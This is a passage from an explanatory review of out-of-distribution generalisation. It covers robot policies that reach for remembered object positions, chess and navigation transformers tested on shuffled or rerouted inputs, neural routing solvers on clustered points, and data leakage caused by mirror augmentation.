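The network can thus find the moved object and already uses this ability, but the direct pathway often overrides it. In the original scenes, the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts even with the direct pathway cut. The pathway adds almost nothing there because both routes lead the arm to the same place. In π0, neither cut led the arm to the moved object.

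### Correcting the network while it runs

Zhang and colleagues turned the two cuts into a correction that needs no further training. At every step of flow matching, they calculate the velocity v as usual. They then calculate it again with the main camera's image patches unable to read the names of objects, and once more with the movement part unable to read the instruction. The differences from v measure the effect of the grounding pathway, v_g, and that of the direct pathway, v_d. The network then follows

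v + 5 v_g − v_d

instead of v. This strengthens the pull towards the object in view and removes the pull of the remembered place. The price is extra computation at every step.

In the position tests of the Object suite, the correction raised π0.5's success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. It raised average success across Object, Goal and Spatial from 31.7 to 44.7 per cent, but lowered success on the original tasks from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. If full recovery means returning to 96.7 per cent, the correction recovered about 30 per cent of the loss in Object and 20 per cent on average. On the milder layouts of LIBERO-Plus, it lowered success from 85.8 to 82.5 per cent.

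The remaining failures have several causes. For barbecue sauce, the network's attention barely favoured the right object, so there was no useful signal to strengthen, and neither half of the correction helped. For objects that had moved more than 30 centimetres, the correction raised the share of attempts in which the gripper first closed on the target from 24 to 50 per cent, but the robot completed the task in only 13 per cent. When the researchers replaced v_g with a push in the true direction of the object, the 50 per cent rose to 81, so the signal often points the right way but is too weak or unsteady. Even after reaching the object, the robot still has to grasp it, carry it and put it down.

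Dalal and colleagues argue that behaviour cloning overwrites what the vision-language model had learned, and they instead try to prevent this during training. On a real arm, a policy trained to pick up a green mug went for the green mug 90 per cent of the time when told to pick up a pink one. Their method keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the policy when its internal values drift from the copy's. It also trains the policy to name the direction of each movement, such as "left" or "up". Success with exchanged positions rose from 2.3 to 22.6 per cent. Freezing the vision-language part completely gave zero success, as did mixing ordinary image-and-text exercises into the training. Preserving the model's knowledge of images seems to help, but a policy also has to learn to use that knowledge for movement, and demonstrations in one layout hardly require it to.

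### Demonstrations in thousands of layouts

Singh and Kanjilal changed the demonstrations themselves. Their policy, RageVLA, learned from 132,610 recordings that a program derived from LIBERO's human ones. The program cuts a recording into phases, such as the approach and the grasp, and assigns each to the object or fixture that it acts on. It then moves that object and carries the gripper's path along with it. Write O for the old position and orientation of the object, O′ for the new one, and G for the gripper's at some moment in the recording. The new position and orientation of the gripper is

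G′ = O′ O⁻¹ G

O⁻¹G gives the gripper's position relative to the object, and O′ converts it to a position in the room based on the object's new place. The program joins the phases with connecting movements, replays the result in the simulator and keeps it only if the task succeeds. In about 70 per cent of attempts, it scatters the objects and furniture over the whole area that the table and the robot's reach allow, and in the rest it makes smaller shifts. The program also moves tasks to other rooms and tables, and each instruction comes in up to 21 wordings.

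The policy's input is also unusual because it includes a list of the objects and their positions. A separate detector, trained with exact labels from the simulator, produces this list, and the positions are usually correct to within 3 millimetres. The policy's other inputs are the instruction and summaries of the main image and the wrist camera's view. The whole system has 0.21 billion weights, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5.

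The table shows the percentage of position tests that RageVLA and π0.5 passed, with and without the correction by Zhang and colleagues. The two columns for π0.5 without the correction come from different test runs.

| Suite | π0.5, leaderboard | RageVLA | π0.5, run by Zhang and colleagues | π0.5 with their correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 17 | 94 | 17 | 41 |
| Spatial | 20 | 53 | 45 | 52 |
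| Goal | 38 | 36 | 33 | 41 |
| LIBERO-10 | 8 | 51 | not tested | not tested |

RageVLA succeeds in 59 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 96 per cent on the original tasks, a loss of 37 points that is about half that of π0.5. It lost almost nothing on the Object tasks but did no better than π0.5 on the Goal tasks. Singh and Kanjilal claim the best LIBERO-PRO result for any vision-language-action model, though not for language models that write a program for each task. They also shifted the target in steps. At 28 centimetres, π0.5 failed almost completely, while RageVLA succeeded in 86.5 per cent of attempts when the target moved in one direction but only 49.5 per cent in the other.

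To check that the policy acts on the positions it receives, the researchers assigned each object in the list the position of another and left the camera images unchanged. Success in the Object suite's original layouts fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent. A policy that replayed a memorised movement would have done best in these layouts, and the false list would not have affected it. With the list removed, the policy still scored 96.5 per cent in the original layouts and 69 per cent when objects had swapped places, so it can also locate objects from its other inputs.

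This is good evidence that RageVLA does not share π0.5's habit, but it does not show that a network can handle layouts unlike those it trained on. Singh and Kanjilal took no layouts from LIBERO-PRO, but they say that their program can produce layouts with exchanged positions. The position test is out-of-distribution for π0.5, whose LIBERO training had one layout per task, but much less so for RageVLA. This also makes it harder to attribute the 64 per cent of failures in Goal to unfamiliar positions, and the article does not explain them.

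The study does not separate the effect of the varied demonstrations from that of the object list, since π0.5 had neither. It reports one training run, done entirely in simulation, and the detector recognizes only the kinds of object and furniture that occur in LIBERO. A real robot would need another source for the exact labels.

Varying the layout also leaves other regularities in the training data. The program never changed the colours or textures of objects. When LIBERO-PRO changed the look of objects in LIBERO-10, RageVLA succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts and π0.5 in 92 per cent. Tsagkas and colleagues found a similar gap on a real robot arm. In their demonstrations, the objects' positions varied, but the robot always turned the carrot and always moved the banana back. After training on these demonstrations with its vision-language part frozen, π0.5 had little trouble going to the right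 object, but it usually moved the banana back when told to turn it.

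## From orderly training data to random, rerouted and real layouts

In tasks such as chess and street navigation, researchers can remove a regularity of the training data without changing the rules. The rules of chess still apply when the pieces start in a shuffled order, and a street still leads to the same corner when a driver takes a detour. A program can check every move, and a wrong move is easier to interpret than a robot's failed grasp, which can have many causes.

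### Chess positions left out of training

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights on about 525 million positions from games on the chess site Lichess. Each position came with the best move according to Stockfish, a strong chess program that searches through possible continuations. The transformer takes the position as a line of text and, without searching, gives a probability to each of 1,968 moves. The researchers use the most probable move, even if it is illegal.

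Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. Some tests used such positions. Others used the starting positions of *Chess960*, a variant that keeps the aim of the game but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into the same order for both players. The most extreme test used invented boards with up to 15 white knights.

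| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Same move as Stockfish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with unusual pieces | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Boards crowded with knights | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The network still almost always followed the rules. In the puzzles with unusual pieces, it made only four illegal moves, each time by moving a *pinned* piece, which can't move because that would expose the king. It made a legal move in the other 338 puzzles that contained a pinned piece.

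The quality of the moves is harder to judge from the table. A puzzle has only one good move, so agreement with Stockfish is strong evidence that the network chose well. In other positions, several moves may be about equally good, so a move that differs from Stockfish's may not be a mistake. The network found the whole sequence of moves in 54.7 per cent of the unusual puzzles, not far below the 58.8 per cent for ordinary ones.

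This applies especially to starting positions. The network's move was among Stockfish's ten best in 88.8 per cent of the Chess960 starts, but a player has at most 20 legal moves there, and only about 12 excluding single-square pawn moves. In 695 of the 959 shuffled positions (72 per cent), the network advanced one of the same two pawns by two squares. Stockfish chose one of these two moves in only 28 per cent of the positions and varied its opening much more with the arrangement of the pieces. The network seems to have kept an opening pattern from ordinary chess.

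### Whole games from shuffled positions

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish. It played 100 games against each. With a draw counted as half a point, it scored 61 per cent in standard chess and came third of six. In Chess960 it scored 36 per cent and finished above only the weakest version. Opening mistakes can't explain the lower score, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games.

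Illegal moves might explain part of it. The network's moves were legal 99.36 per cent of the time in Chess960 and 99.92 per cent in standard chess. At those rates, over 40 moves, more than a fifth of Chess960 games would contain an illegal move, compared with about 3 per cent of standard games. How much this mattered depends on how the tournament treated such moves.

The network's Lichess rating was no lower in Chess960 (1571) than in standard chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces weakens them too. But the network's opponents were very different in the two variants. Their average rating was 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960, and 14 per cent of the standard games were against humans, compared with 57 per cent of the Chess960 games. The tournament is better evidence because the opponents were the same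 in both variants.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), whose training method Mészáros and colleagues followed, reports a large drop in rating for a much smaller transformer with 9 million weights. Its Lichess rating was 2054 in fast standard games and 1539 in Chess960, where it played against other programs. These ratings also come from different groups of opponents, so the difference of 515 points is only a rough measure.

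### Do chess concepts survive the shuffle?

The network's weaker play might come from a failure to recognise familiar strategic features in unfamiliar positions. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for this failure in the 270-million-weight transformer from the 2024 study (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025). They recorded the transformer's internal values and trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to predict a property of the position from those values. One such property is the presence of a knight outpost, a strong square from which enemy pawns can't easily drive the knight away.

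The researchers trained three kinds of probe on standard positions for each of six concepts, then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled. Accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons. With one kind of probe, for example, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent. The abstract gives the drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but the drops in the results range from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and only four exceed ten.

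Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but their control weakens this conclusion. In half of the comparisons, probes trained and tested only on Chess960 positions were less accurate than probes trained on standard chess. The researchers suggest that the shuffled positions are harder for the network to interpret. But each concept had only 40 positions, which may be too few to train a probe, and the standard positions came from a different collection. The tournament is stronger evidence that something other than the rules failed to carry over.

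### Random walks and orderly walks on a grid

The chess studies varied only the test positions. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) also varied how orderly the training data were. Its networks have the design of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million weights. Each example describes a walk on a 4×4 grid, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", where the two-letter names stand for cells. These names change from one grid to the next, so a network has to infer the arrangement from the walk.

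One network, the *foraging* model, learned to predict the next direction and cell in random walks of 120 steps. A second, the *shortest-path* model, read an orderly walk that visited each of the 16 cells exactly once and then had to write a shortest route between two of them. The researchers also made a *hybrid* by training the shortest-path model further on the same task, with random walks of 10 to 50 steps instead of the orderly ones.

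On a 5×5 grid, the foraging model predicted 98.3 per cent of next steps correctly. The shortest-path model found only 3.6 per cent of the routes between opposite edges, which require four steps in the same direction, one more than a 4×4 grid allows.

However, the two scores measure different tasks. Any legal step counts as correct for the foraging model, and on a random walk through a 5×5 grid, more than 80 per cent of randomly chosen directions would stay on the grid. The model must still name the right cell, but it only has to get one step right at a time, while a planned route fails if any step is wrong.

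The shortest-path model is more fairly compared with the hybrid, which does the same task. The hybrid found 78 per cent of the routes between opposite edges. It also scored above 97 per cent on the original grid with random walks of 10 to 50 steps, while the shortest-path model scored zero with walks of any length other than 16. The hybrid had trained for longer, but more training on 16-cell walks would hardly have taught the shortest-path model to use walks of other lengths.

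Random walks did not remove the hybrid's difficulty with larger grids. It averaged 42.2 per cent on 5×5 grids and 17.4 per cent on 6×6 grids. On 5×5 grids, it found only 28.6 per cent of the routes longer than six steps, the greatest distance between two cells on the training grid.

### Position inside the grid networks

To see whether the networks had formed a map, Baumgartner and colleagues tried to calculate each cell's coordinates from the networks' internal values. In the foraging model, a simple linear formula did this well from layer 8 of 12, with an R² of about 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. The horizontal and vertical coordinates corresponded to nearly independent directions in these values. In the last layers, the network grouped cells by the moves they allow, so all central cells formed one group.

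The researchers also erased the internal values for all earlier direction words and asked the model to complete loops of 4 to 12 steps. Accuracy was close to zero when they erased the values in the early layers, but 100 per cent when they did so from layer 8 on. By layer 8, the model had evidently turned the series of directions into a position and no longer needed the directions.

The other two networks showed no such change. Their accuracy recovered only gradually from layer to layer, and they used the direction words throughout. The hybrid handled new walks better than the shortest-path model but apparently worked in the same way. This suggests that random data do not produce a map by themselves, at least when they come late in training. The foraging model differed in both task and data, and the experiment does not show which produced its map.

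In the shortest-path model, Baumgartner and colleagues found that cells on opposite sides of the horizontal midline had almost the same internal values, which they attribute to the symmetry of the orderly walks. Their example pairs are puzzling, though, because the cells in each pair are two rows apart, while mirror partners on a 4×4 grid are one or three rows apart.

### Taxi routes without detours

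*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had earlier made a similar comparison on a real map of Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Its transformers learned to predict a taxi ride's next turn from the ride's origin, destination and previous turns, with turns given as compass directions. One training set contained shortest routes, another contained routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and a third contained random walks. The three sets shared the same map but differed in which parts of it the rides used.

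On standard tests, all three networks predicted legal next turns nearly 100 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of origin and destination.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why legal next moves are weak evidence of a correct map. Players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and any column that is not full is a legal choice. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because it can go wrong only by picking a full column.

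They therefore tested longer sequences. Two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination should allow exactly the same continuations. The *compression score* measures how well a network meets this condition, from 0 to 1. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, while keeping the destination reachable. The table shows the percentage of rides that remained valid for different probabilities of a detour at each turn.

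| Training routes | Compression score | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with changed street lengths | 0.05 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

When the detour probability was 1 per cent, the network trained on shortest routes failed on about three in ten rides. Its training rides never left the best route, so it had no examples of how to get back. The network trained on random walks was far more robust, but some of the difference may be due to the amount of data, since it trained on 91 million rides and the shortest-route network trained on 2.9 million.

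Even the network trained on random walks seemed to have a poor map. Vafa and colleagues had it generate 6,400 rides and drew a street map that would fit them, using real streets wherever possible. The map included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When they added random errors to correct rides at the same rate as the network's, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random slips.

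The study found the same contrast in Othello, a board game. When the researchers forced unexpected moves on the networks, one trained on randomly generated games still made almost no illegal moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

### A good map and a lost position

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a nearly complete map inside the taxi network trained on random walks. They calculated a characteristic pattern for each intersection by averaging the network's internal values over rides through that intersection and subtracting the overall average. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time by finding the pattern closest to the network's current values.

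To test whether the network uses these patterns, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's actual intersection with the pattern for a place next to the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network then usually chose the turn that leads from that place to the destination. The patterns also contained information about the streets. Given the network's internal values and a turn, a simple linear formula identified the next intersection in 89.2 per cent of cases, at intersections not used to fit it.

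The network stores more than 4,500 patterns in a small part of its internal space, where they overlap. The signal for the current intersection is usually strong enough to stand out. If it weakens, another intersection's pattern can dominate, and the network may output a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the signal weakened most when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up only 0.1 per cent of those in rides like the training rides, compared with 5.4 per cent in a test similar to the one behind the strange map. Forced detours create more of them because they repeatedly push the taxi away from its destination. So even in training data generated by random walks, a taxi that had travelled for a long time was rarely far from its destination.

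The researchers then strengthened the pattern of the correct intersection after every move. In the test without detours, the share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. In a severe detour test, the success rate rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, so about three quarters of the failures remained. Losing track of the position is clearly one cause of failure, but this result doesn't show that it is the main cause under detours.

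The results for the networks trained on shortest routes agree much better with the original conclusion. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections with the same reliability. These networks did have an internal signal for the direction of the destination, which would help on a direct route but does not indicate which streets exist. Vafa and colleagues had reported that a probe found the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time in these networks too. That figure is an average over all positions in the test rides, whereas the lower percentages count intersections that pass a threshold.

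According to Beckmann and colleagues, Vafa and other co-authors found in later work in 2025 that sequence models tend to group states with the same legal next moves, and saw this as a weakness. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network but argue that it also protects the network. If the network confuses two intersections that allow the same turns, its next turn is still legal, and it can use its record of recent positions to recover. The foraging model's last layers grouped cells in much the same way.

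### Tours through evenly scattered points

A neural route planner's training data can itself be random points. The *travelling salesman problem* is to find the shortest closed tour that visits every point in a set once. Many neural solvers build the tour one point at a time. Their training sets usually contain points scattered uniformly over a square, so every location is equally likely. Real towns and the connections on a computer chip tend to form clusters, lines and empty areas, which uniform scattering almost never produces.

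Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, examined three solvers trained on sets of 100 uniformly distributed points. Two of them, AM and POMO, follow a fixed pattern. POMO moves clockwise around its starting point and AM anticlockwise, and both alternate between the edge of the point set and its interior. This pattern works tolerably when the points are spread evenly, but on clustered points it makes the solver jump back and forth between clusters, which adds a lot of distance.

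The third solver, LEHD, devotes most of its layers to choosing the next point and adapts more to the layout. Askari and colleagues showed this by replacing the internal representation of the tour's starting point with that of a point in a different direction. LEHD often visited the remaining points in a very different order, sometimes nearly in reverse, as if to finish near the new starting point. POMO's order hardly changed. On a measure where 1 means an identical order, POMO's score stayed at about 0.96 however large the change of direction, while LEHD's fell from 0.77 to 0.39 as the change grew.

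When the researchers retrained POMO on clustered points, its tours became shorter on all seven kinds of layout tested. It kept its pattern of swings and its direction of rotation, but now made most of its swings within one cluster before moving to the next.

A larger network also helps. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) tested solvers of different sizes, all trained on uniform sets of 100 points. On uniform sets of 1,000 points, the smallest network's tours were 2.17 per cent longer than the reference solution, and the largest network's were 0.58 per cent longer. Larger networks generally did better on other layouts too, but clustered points remained the hardest. Pushing uniformly placed points away from a centre, or pulling them towards it, made little difference.

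### Tours through towns and chip designs

*Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) took published solvers trained on uniformly distributed points and tested them on 228 sets of points from other sources. Of these, 81 came from TSPLIB, a well-known mixed collection, 27 were sets of places in individual countries, 98 were chip designs and 22 were artificial clustered sets. The table shows the percentage by which the tours were longer than the best known ones. The last three methods are hand-designed and involve no learning.

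| Method | Under 1,000 points | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEHD | 4.9 | 20.1 | 49.4 |
| L2C-Insert | 4.4 | 18.1 | 30.9 |
| L2R | 5.9 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 25.3 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Random insertion | 10.6 | 15.3 | 16.4 |
| LKH-3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

*Nearest neighbour* always goes to the closest unvisited point, and *random insertion* takes the points in random order and puts each where it lengthens the tour least. Both are very simple, yet random insertion beat LEHD and L2C-Insert on all but the smallest sets. LEHD did even worse on the largest sets than its average suggests, because the average covers only the 11 of 50 sets it solved. On the other 39, it exceeded its memory or time limit or produced tours more than twice as long as the best known.

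Size accounts for part of this decline, since most of the test sets had far more points than those in training, but probably not all of it. Ba and colleagues report that most neural solvers designed to generalise beat the comparable hand-designed methods on uniform points across a range of sizes, but several lost that advantage on the 228 sets. Even in the group with the smallest sets, ten solvers that build a tour in a single pass produced tours 4 to 9 per cent longer than the best known. The gaps of 0.58 to 2.17 per cent on 1,000 uniform points were much smaller, although they came from different networks. The averages combine towns, chips and artificial clusters, so they do not show how much longer the tours became on each kind of layout.

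L2R performed well at every size. It uses the distances between points directly and narrows down the possible next points before choosing one. A solver called DRHG, which repeatedly improves a finished tour, did better, with gaps of 0.1, 1.5 and 4.5 per cent in the three groups. But in the middle group it took about 48 minutes per set on average, while the hand-designed program LKH-3 took about ten and produced almost perfect tours.

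### The regularities each network needed

The networks depended on only some of the regularities in their training data. The table lists changes they handled well and the regularities whose absence caused most of the decline in performance.

| Network | Handled well | Depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Chess transformer | Unusual pieces and shuffled starts, when judged by legal moves and puzzles | Standard chess positions, for playing whole games well |
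| Foraging model | A larger grid, one step at a time | No clear dependence in these tests |
| Shortest-path model | New orderly walks on the training grid | Walks of exactly 16 cells and a 4×4 grid |
| Taxi network, shortest routes | New pairs of origin and destination | Rides that stay on the best route |
| Taxi network, random walks | Occasional and even frequent detours | Being near the destination late in a ride |
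| POMO | New sets of evenly scattered points | An even spread of points |

Whether the training data were random does not explain this pattern. Random walks helped the taxi network because they exposed it to many of the situations that a detour creates. Random points did not help POMO with clusters because scattering points evenly almost never produces one. POMO improved when the researchers added clusters to its training data, much as networks handled loops better once their training mazes contained some. A random generator can also produce a situation too rarely for the network to learn to handle it reliably, as happened with taxis that were still far from their destination after 60 moves.

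## What mirroring leaves in training data and test sets

Researchers have to know which kind of layout is missing from the training data before they can add it, as they did with clusters and loops. *Flip augmentation*, which adds mirrored copies of the training examples to the training set, takes about one line of code. On the flag boards, it would make the rule "go to the top-left block" fail half of the time in training. But mirrored copies can carry marks that distinguish them from the originals, turn up in the test set as duplicates, or train a network to treat left and right as interchangeable in a task where they are not.

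### Telling a mirrored photograph from an original

Flip augmentation assumes that a mirrored example is as likely as the original. If P(x) is the probability of a picture x, and T(x) is its reflection, the assumption is

P(x) = P(T(x))

In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell mirrored photographs from originals. If every photograph were exactly as likely as its mirror image, no network could be right more than half of the time. They wanted to find out how far real photographs depart from this equality, and they call the departure visual chirality.

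Visual chirality is a property of a collection of pictures, not of an object. A left hand differs from its mirror image, but photographs show left and right hands about equally often, so a hand alone is little help in telling whether a photograph has been mirrored. A mug is symmetrical, but if everyone photographed mugs with the handle on the right, a handle on the left would indicate a mirrored photograph.

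The researchers used 700,000 Instagram photographs of people and a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet pictures. When they shrank each photograph to 512 by 512 pixels, the network was right 92 per cent of the time. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced its answers often highlighted the corners of the picture, where JPEG compression can leave marks. When the researchers instead cut a random window of the same size from each photograph, accuracy fell to 80 per cent. Many of the most confident answers now depended on text, which runs backwards in a mirror. A network trained and tested only on photographs without text still reached 74 per cent.

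To find the remaining cues, Lin and colleagues sorted the text-free test photographs into 500 groups, using the network's internal values at the spot that most influenced its decision. The groups that were easy to interpret showed watches, which people usually wear on the left wrist, shirts that button on a consistent side, and phones held up to take a picture in a mirror. A group of faces was harder to explain. A network recognised mirrored faces with 81 per cent accuracy in a separate collection of 70,000 portraits, and still scored 60 per cent on another collection. People in the first collection parted their hair from left to right about twice as often as the other way, and more than two thirds looked towards the left. The researchers offer these patterns as preliminary explanations.

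Lin and colleagues also tested the three Instagram networks on general photographs from Flickr, many of them without people. The networks' scores fell from 92 per cent to 57, from 80 to 59 and from 74 to 55. The network that scored best on Instagram did not score best on Flickr, which would make sense if much of its advantage came from marks at the edges of the Instagram pictures.

Signs of mirroring can become a shortcut when they correlate with the right answer. Suppose a designer has too few pictures of cups on the right of a table and makes more by mirroring pictures of cups on the left. A network could then learn to associate signs of mirroring with cups on the right. Lin and colleagues did not test such a case, but their results suggest that the mirrored pictures would often contain these signs.

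### Why a camera leaves marks

Some of these signs are invisible to people and have nothing to do with what the photograph shows. Write J for the processing that turns a scene into a stored picture. Lin and colleagues prove that J cannot introduce a difference between originals and reflections if it gives the same result before and after mirroring:

J(T(x)) = T(J(x))

If a scene and its reflection are equally likely, so are the pictures that the processing J makes of them. If mirroring before J gives the same result as mirroring after it, those two pictures are also mirror images of each other, so a stored picture is as likely as its mirror image. Otherwise, J may leave traces that distinguish a picture from its mirror image.

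Most digital cameras use a grid of filters to measure only one colour at each pixel. In one row, the filters alternate between green and red, and in the next between blue and green. The camera estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. A row of four pixels with green, red, green and red filters becomes red, green, red and green when mirrored, so mirroring the scene before processing gives slightly different colours from mirroring the finished picture. A row of five pixels begins and ends with green, so its filter pattern is the same when mirrored. Colour reconstruction therefore leaves no trace of mirroring if the picture is an odd number of pixels wide.

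JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks and stores each one approximately. The blocks for brightness cover 8 by 8 pixels, and those for colour usually cover 16 by 16. If the width is a multiple of 16, the blocks fall in the same places after mirroring. Otherwise there is an incomplete block at the right edge, which mirroring moves to the left. No width is both odd and a multiple of 16, so at least one of the two steps leaves a mark at every width.

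Lin and colleagues checked these predictions with pictures of random noise, which contain no text, watches or faces. They trained a separate network for each of nine combinations.

| Processing | 99 pixels wide | 100 pixels wide | 112 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour reconstruction | No mark | Mark | Mark |
| JPEG compression | Mark | Mark | No mark |
| Both | Mark | Mark | Mark |

The networks distinguished mirrored noise from original noise almost perfectly in the cases where the table predicts that mirroring leaves a mark, and never did better than 50 per cent in the cases where it predicts none.

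Random cropping, which had helped with the Instagram photographs, removes the mark that either step leaves on its own. The reflection of the colour grid looks like the same grid shifted by one pixel, and a random crop hides where the grid began. A step can therefore fail the condition and still leave no usable mark in the training data. But cropping does not remove the mark that the two steps leave together, because it does not change the position of one grid relative to the other. If the top row of each JPEG block begins with a green pixel in the original, it begins with a red one in the mirrored picture, wherever the crop lies. On cropped noise that had gone through both steps, a network was right 100 per cent of the time.

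Lin and colleagues studied only one method of colour reconstruction, and real cameras apply many more steps. They suspect that some groups in the Instagram data, those centred on sharp edges, still reflected marks left by this processing. It is not known how much of the 74 per cent came from these marks.

### A test layout whose reflection is in the training set

Maze pictures drawn by a program have no camera marks, but mirroring can spoil a test on them in another way. If a layout consists of a start cell and a different goal cell, a 4×4 grid with no walls has 16 × 15 = 240 layouts. Reflecting the grid left to right moves every cell to another column, so no layout is its own mirror image, and the 240 layouts form 120 pairs.

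Now split the layouts at random, with 192 for training and 48 for testing. The mirror image of any given test layout is one of the 239 other layouts, of which 192 are in the training set. The probability that it is there is

192 / 239 ≈ 80.3 per cent

On average, about 39 of the 48 test layouts have their mirror image in the training set. A check for identical examples would miss these mirrored duplicates, because no layout occurs twice.

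Flip augmentation causes leakage, which means that information from the test set gets into training. When the training program mirrors a training layout, it often produces a test layout, together with the right answer. A program that could only store the answers to its training layouts would have no answer for any test layout without flip augmentation, but would score about 80 per cent with it. A high score on held-out layouts therefore does not rule out memorisation here, as it normally would.

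Rotations increase the overlap between the training and test sets. If the training program uses all eight rotations and reflections of the square, the 240 layouts form only 33 groups of equivalent layouts, and each test layout has a more than 99 per cent chance of having an equivalent in the training set.

The usual advice is to augment only after splitting the data. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns that otherwise the test set may consist mostly of variants of training examples. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) lists the same mistake, which it calls "late split", as a cause of leakage in studies of brain scans. This advice is usually enough for photographs, because a collection seldom contains the exact mirror image of a picture unless someone put it there. It is not enough for the 4×4 grid, because the generator produces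 both members of each mirror-image pair.

If a data set contains a random share f of all possible layouts, the chance that a test layout's mirror image is in the training set is roughly 0.8 × f. For the flag boards, f is practically zero because the walls are random. The problem is serious for small puzzles and for any task where researchers list every possible layout and then split the list into training and test sets.

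Real collections also contain many near-copies unrelated to mirroring. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-duplicates in the training set for 3.3 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10 per cent of those in CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. In a collection of brain scans, *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) found such near-duplicates for 569 of 1,600 test images, or 35.6 per cent. An audit that compares pixels in the same positions would miss mirrored copies unless it also compared each image with the reflections of the others.

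### Splitting by symmetry class

The remedy is to put each group of equivalent layouts, called a *symmetry class*, entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, instead of dividing up layouts individually. For left-right reflection on the 4×4 grid, each class is a pair made up of a layout and its mirror image.

1. Number the cells from 0 to 15, row by row, and write each layout as its start and goal. A start in cell 1 with a goal in cell 14 becomes (1, 14).
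2. Do the same for the mirror image, which here is (2, 13).
3. Use whichever of the two comes first in numerical order as the label of both layouts. Here it is (1, 14).
4. Assign the 120 labels at random, 96 to training and 24 to testing, and put every layout where its label goes.

The two sets still contain 192 and 48 layouts, but no test layout has its mirror image in training. The program that only stores answers now scores zero, with or without flip augmentation. If training also uses rotations, the label has to be the first of the layout's eight rotated and mirrored versions. On a grid with an odd number of columns, some layouts are their own mirror images, and each forms a class by itself.

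The brain-scan study applied the same idea to near-duplicates. It sorted 5,616 training images into 2,904 groups, then set whole groups aside for validation so that near-copies stayed together.

Keeping mirrored pairs together also lets researchers compare a network's answers to the two members of each pair, as measures such as mirror error and flip violation do.

### Left teeth and right teeth

Flip augmentation can also do harm when the test set is clean, if the right answer depends on which side something is on. Dentists, for instance, number left and right teeth differently. In *Scaling nnU-Net for CBCT Segmentation*, Isensee, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) trained a network to label 42 structures in three-dimensional jaw scans. Their software, nnU-Net, mirrors training scans along all three axes by default. When it mirrors a jaw from left to right, each tooth moves to the other side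 but keeps its original label.

The researchers measured the result with the *Dice coefficient*, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and the true region, divided by the sum of their sizes. A perfect prediction scores 1. Across all 480 scans, turning off left-right mirroring raised the score from 0.82 to 0.86. On the 63 scans whose field of view matched that of the test scans, it rose from 0.74 to 0.91.

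Turning off the other two kinds of mirroring as well did not help. On the 63 scans, with all other settings equal, the score was 0.91 with only left-right mirroring off and 0.89 with all mirroring off. A likely reason is that an upside-down jaw is easy to recognise as upside down, whereas a jaw mirrored from left to right looks like an ordinary jaw. Left-right mirroring therefore gives the network nearly the same picture with two different sets of names.

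A visible trace of mirroring can be useful. Isensee and colleagues say that left-right mirroring is usually not a concern because a network can work out which side is which from the placement of the organs. If it can tell that a scan is mirrored, it can learn one set of labels for ordinary scans and another for mirrored ones. Jaw scans seem to contain too few clues for a network to do this.

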